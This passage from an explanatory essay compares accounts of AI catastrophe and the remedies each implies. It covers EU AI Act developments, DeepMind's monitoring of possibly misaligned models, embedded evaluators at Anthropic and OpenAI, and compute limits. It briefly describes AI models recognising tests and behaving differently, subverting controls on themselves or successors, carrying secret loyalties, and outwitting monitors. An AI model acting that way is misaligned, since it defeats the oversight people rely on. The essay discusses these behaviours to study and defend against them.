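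The European Union has gone further than either of these efforts, but it has also delayed some of its rules. On 2 December, it began to ban "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of people, as the European Commission (December 2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, comes from an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July. The National Law Review (July 2026) notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others.

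This combination fits Kulveit and colleagues' view that costly rules are the hardest to keep. Few important companies depend on nudification apps, so banning them costs Europe's economy almost nothing. The high-risk duties cover systems that employers, banks and public authorities want to use. But the Commission gave a more ordinary reason when it proposed the postponement, saying that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. A delay for that reason could end when the standards arrive.

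Nobody wrote down each account's predictions for 2026 in advance, which makes it easy to fit them to events afterwards. A fair reconstruction might look like this:

| What happened | If competition decides the outcome | If particular people decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of American income reached a record low | Expected, and likely to continue under any government | Possible, but not something the account predicts |
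| Young people's prospects worsened in some AI-exposed jobs | Expected at most competing firms, whoever runs them | Expected only where managers choose to hire fewer |
| Congress didn't pass the ban on superintelligence | Expected, because the country would fear falling behind | Depends on who leads Congress and the White House |
| Nonprofits sued five developers | The suit fails, or other developers take over the work | One court could change the outcome |
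| The EU banned nudification apps | Expected, because the ban costs little | Expected if enough politicians want it |
| The EU postponed its high-risk duties | Expected, and likely to happen again | Different leaders could have kept to the original dates |

Most of these events barely favour one account over the other. Congress rarely passes any bill within three months, let alone one this ambitious. If the bill had a 1% chance of becoming law by December under the structural account and a 3% chance under the agential account, then its failure had a probability of 99% under the first and 97% under the second. The lawsuit was only three weeks old in early December, so its outcome can't yet count as evidence for either account.

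The evidence supports Jedlička's view somewhat more than the view that the public is passive. People opposed AI through a legislature and the courts before most of them had lost anything, and Europe and the United States responded differently, as he expected. But apart from the EU's ban on nudification apps, the opposition had not yet stopped anything. That ban also protects people from a harm they can easily see, while gradual disempowerment might come from systems that most people find useful.

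The high-risk duties will be a better test as December 2027 approaches. If the standards are ready and the EU postpones the duties again because its companies are falling behind, competition will be the more likely explanation for the delay. If the duties take effect and companies comply without losing much business to foreign rivals, Europe will have shown that a government can limit valuable uses of AI and still compete.

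## What each account recommends

People who disagree about what would cause a catastrophe also disagree about how to prevent one. Critch compares two kinds of remedy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. One is to give every firm and AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other is to reduce competition between them to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for them to interact. Critch considers both valuable and "arguably necessary". But governments and companies have limited money and attention, and some of the measures work against each other.

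| What decides the outcome | Measure | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Alignment research | A system with the right goals has no reason to turn on people |
| An AI system | Testing before deployment | Developers find dangerous behaviour while they can still hold the system back |
| An AI system | Power to halt | People can stop a system that passed its tests but shouldn't have |
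| Particular people | Shared control of the strongest systems | Nobody can order a seizure of power alone |
| Particular people | Checks on secret loyalties | A plotter can't count on hidden instructions staying hidden |
| Particular people | Protection for whistleblowers | Employees can report a plot or an ignored warning |
| Structure | Treaties with verification | States can hold back without fearing that rivals are cheating |
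| Structure | Liability | Carelessness costs money, so it is less of an advantage |
| Structure | Limits that bind all competitors | Careful firms don't lose business to careless ones |
| Structure | Redistribution | People have an income even without wages |
| Structure | Institutions that keep people's influence | Leaders have to listen to citizens whose work they no longer need |

### If an AI system decides

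Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is training. People can't easily judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so they check it with help from other AI systems, and their judgements guide the training.

The second line of defence is there because training may have failed. DeepMind treats the model as a bank might treat an employee who could be a thief, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. This can prevent harm even if the model has the wrong goals, as long as it can't outwit the monitors.

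To test for misuse, developers give a model tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, such as parts of a cyberattack. If it does well, they restrict access or add safeguards, and another team tries to get past them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders shouldn't test only the finished model. A misaligned model could do harm while its developer is still using it internally, or corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Testing the finished model could not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

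To be able to halt a system, people need a way to work without it as well as a switch. A hospital that can't schedule operations without its AI system can't practically turn it off, so its staff need to keep a slower method ready and practise using it. Somebody also has to be responsible for deciding when to stop. Naming a safety lead helped in a similar way when teams of AI agents treated simulated sepsis patients.

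In 2025, DeepMind chose to concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues left out honest mistakes by AI systems because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from these unlikely. They also left out structural risks, which they call "a much bigger category", because each one often needs its own remedy and an AI developer can't easily create the new norms or institutions that many of them require.

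This is a reasonable division of labour if somebody else works on the structural risks, but every developer could give the same reasons for leaving those risks to others. Shah and colleagues add that their own research may help indirectly, because if developers learn to train models to follow any specification, regulators can require a particular one, even if it is fairly vague.

### If particular people decide

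The people best placed to seize power with an AI system are often the ones in charge of it, so keeping outsiders away isn't enough. Under shared control, certain orders need several people's approval. If five keyholders each have an independent 5% chance of supporting a coup, and any one of them can give the order, the chance that somebody does is 23%. If three have to agree, the chance falls to about 0.1%, but this protection disappears if one person appoints all five.

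Letting any one keyholder act alone is better for stopping a system. If each of five keyholders has an independent 80% chance of recognising an emergency, at least one almost certainly will, but the chance that all five will is only 33%. A company could therefore let any keyholder halt its strongest system but require several to approve giving it new powers. The drawback is that one nervous or obstructive keyholder could stop the system for no good reason.

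Inspectors could look for a secret loyalty in a model by comparing a complete record of its training with what the company says the training was for. They could also give the model the same request from different people and see whether it favours one of them. Asking the model about its loyalties wouldn't be enough. If AI systems helped train the model, the inspectors would have to check those systems too.

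Whistleblower laws can forbid companies from punishing employees who report a danger, and can name an official to whom employees may safely reveal trade secrets. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo leads the White House to set up the committee that decides the outcome. But these laws protect human witnesses, and fewer people will be in a position to witness dangers as AI systems take over the research.

A pivotal act also relies on particular people, but it would give one developer the kind of power these measures are meant to divide.

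### If structure decides

A treaty works best when each side can check that the other is complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

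No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Researchers can partly interpret a model's internal workings, but not well enough to convince every expert. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change while diplomats negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states could begin by sharing information about their military AI, before agreeing on any limits.

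Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favour cooperation, and think that carefully designed deterrence might help. In one proposal, any state that tried to dominate the others with AI could expect them to sabotage its project. Even without a treaty, this threat might discourage a race, but a state that mistook an ordinary data centre for such a project could start a war.

Liability law changes the incentives of every company it covers. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, and a developer liable for all of it would have reason to spend up to that much on prevention. But a company worth $100 billion can't pay more than $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring insurance or fining companies for near misses, though no payment could compensate anybody for human extinction.

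A direct limit avoids this problem because it applies before the damage happens. The proposed US ban on superintelligence would bind every American developer but no foreign ones, so supporters of limits often want treaties as well.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI progressively to give people an income and to subsidise human work in important sectors. Unlike payments alone, the subsidies would leave people with some work they could threaten to stop doing. Governments could also require human approval for critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and insist on laws that citizens can understand without an AI's help.

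Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic processes. They warn that giving citizens more direct power may not be enough, since AI could have changed what citizens want. They don't know how to design institutions that would avoid this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require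 METR to remove certain sensitive details.

Such access strengthens a decision point, because a warning that outsiders know about is harder for a company to ignore. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

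Competition affects even this measure. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where they can't see its evidence.

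After Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

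NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says this access is much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but agrees it falls short of the promise. Apollo can at least tell the public what limits it worked under.

One company's decision evidently influenced its rival, though OpenAI's version is weaker. This is some evidence against the view that no single developer can change the industry. But the companies still decide what to release, and evaluators can't prevent a race by reporting accurately on each company.

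### Limits on computing power

Rules for all competitors need something to measure. Many proposals measure the computing power used to train a model, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. For example, a rule might require a licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. California's 2025 law on advanced AI used the same figure to define which models it covers.

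Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives a reason to doubt such rules. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in December that algorithms are improving so fast that training compute alone no longer shows how capable a model is. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A fixed compute limit would therefore allow more capable models every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in two years.

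On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that plan, countries can safely publish better algorithms because inspectors watch every group of computers large enough to use them dangerously. If a much smaller group is enough, a secret project could use the published algorithms. One reply pointed out that Kaplan had written "most", so the strongest models may have needed more. How much this weakens the plan depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require.

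Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed limits based on *pretraining loss*. This measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so a lower loss means better predictions. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI.

But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In Kaplan's data, as reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might make their models less safe. Anthropic would rather use several measures, including what finished models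 can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new AI, and have independent evaluators work inside the companies.

Limits on computing power could still work if they applied to a whole company instead of a single training run, because spending billions of dollars on computing power is hard to hide. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

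Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict only the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies could still use the rest to serve customers or study safety. Because this limit would give companies a reason to describe capabilities research as something else, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little.

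Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job their chips run, so that compliance with a slowdown can be checked. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. They argue that logs alone wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat, but extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

### Measures that work against each other

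Having fewer developers usually reduces the pressure to race but gives each one more power. For illustration, suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system. Suppose also that the chance of a successful coup is 30% with one developer and falls in proportion to the number of developers because rivals can resist.

| Developers | Catastrophic release | Coup | Either |
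|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 34% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 40% | 3% | 42% |

Someone who worried only about releases would want one developer, and someone who worried only about coups would want ten or more. With these figures, the total risk is lowest with three. But if shared control reduced the chance of a coup with one developer to 5%, the total risk would be only about 10%. Merging projects therefore makes more sense if people first find a way to share control that the person in charge can't undo.

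Any authority strong enough to enforce a limit raises the same problem. A government that can inspect every data centre and shut down every illegal project could exempt a project of its own. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President stops OpenBrain's American rivals, and a small group ends up controlling superintelligent AI.

People also disagree about whether to hand decisions to aligned AI. Davidson and Shulman hope honest AI advisers would warn leaders about a catastrophe in time to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions that rely on AI for decisions may already be losing the human influence that kept them working for people. But they also suggest developing AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors.

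Whether an AI delegate helps depends on what happens when the person it represents disagrees with it. A trade union could use one to negotiate with an employer's AI and still reject the deal it brings back. If the negotiations became so fast and complicated that no member could judge the deal, the union would have to accept whatever its delegate recommended. A rule that left time for a human decision would help, but only if the employer had to wait as well.

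### A choice between two measures

Consider two measures that cost the same. Measure A removes 40% of the agential risk and 5% of the structural risk, as better tests for dangerous behaviour might. Measure B removes 10% of the agential risk and 30% of the structural risk, as a treaty might. These numbers are invented. If *s* is the structural share of the total risk, the measures remove these fractions of the total:

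A: 0.40(1 − *s*) + 0.05*s* = 0.40 − 0.35*s*

B: 0.10(1 − *s*) + 0.30*s* = 0.10 + 0.20*s*

The two are equal when *s* is 0.30/0.55, or about 55%, and B is better above that.

| Structural share of the risk | Removed by A | Removed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 14% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 20% |
| 80% | 12% | 26% |

A treaty may also fail to win enough support. If B had a 50% chance of taking effect, and did nothing if it failed, it would be the better choice only if structure accounted for more than about 78% of the risk. So someone who believes that most of the risk is structural could still choose to work on something else first.

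The calculation assumes that all risk is either agential or structural, but many scenarios are mixed. In an earlier example, competing developers had an 88% chance of producing a system that could take over, and a committee then had a 60% chance of making the wrong decision about it. The total risk was about 53%, all of which depended on both causes. If A and B reduce the two chances by the percentages above, A lowers the total to about 30% and B lowers it to about 33%. A is now slightly better, and the result can't be reversed by changing the structural share, because no part of the risk is purely structural. Both measures together would lower the risk to about 19%.

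### Measures useful on every account

Because people don't know which account is right, a measure that helps under all of them would be especially valuable, and transparency is an obvious candidate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee their AI agents. Publishing these figures could help people notice a dangerous system, make a private project harder to hide, and reassure rivals that a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

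But transparency can make a race worse. In the race model, teams that knew everyone's capability often took greater risks than teams that knew nothing. A company that learns its rival has automated most of its research may hurry to catch up. Publishing a company's precautions is safer than publishing its progress, though some figures, such as AI's share of research, reveal both.

Better security against theft keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and lets a careful leader slow down without losing its lead to a thief. But it has a similar drawback, because it can preserve a monopoly and make it easier for insiders to hide a plot. Even alignment research could make a coup easier by making AI systems more obedient.

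Protection for whistleblowers has fewer disadvantages. An employee could report a warning that managers have ignored, a secret loyalty or a training run that breaks a treaty. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain and revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. But by then the Soviet Union had been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention for more than a decade. Whistleblowers are also less useful when there is no secret to reveal, which might be the case if firms and governments replaced people with AI openly and legally.
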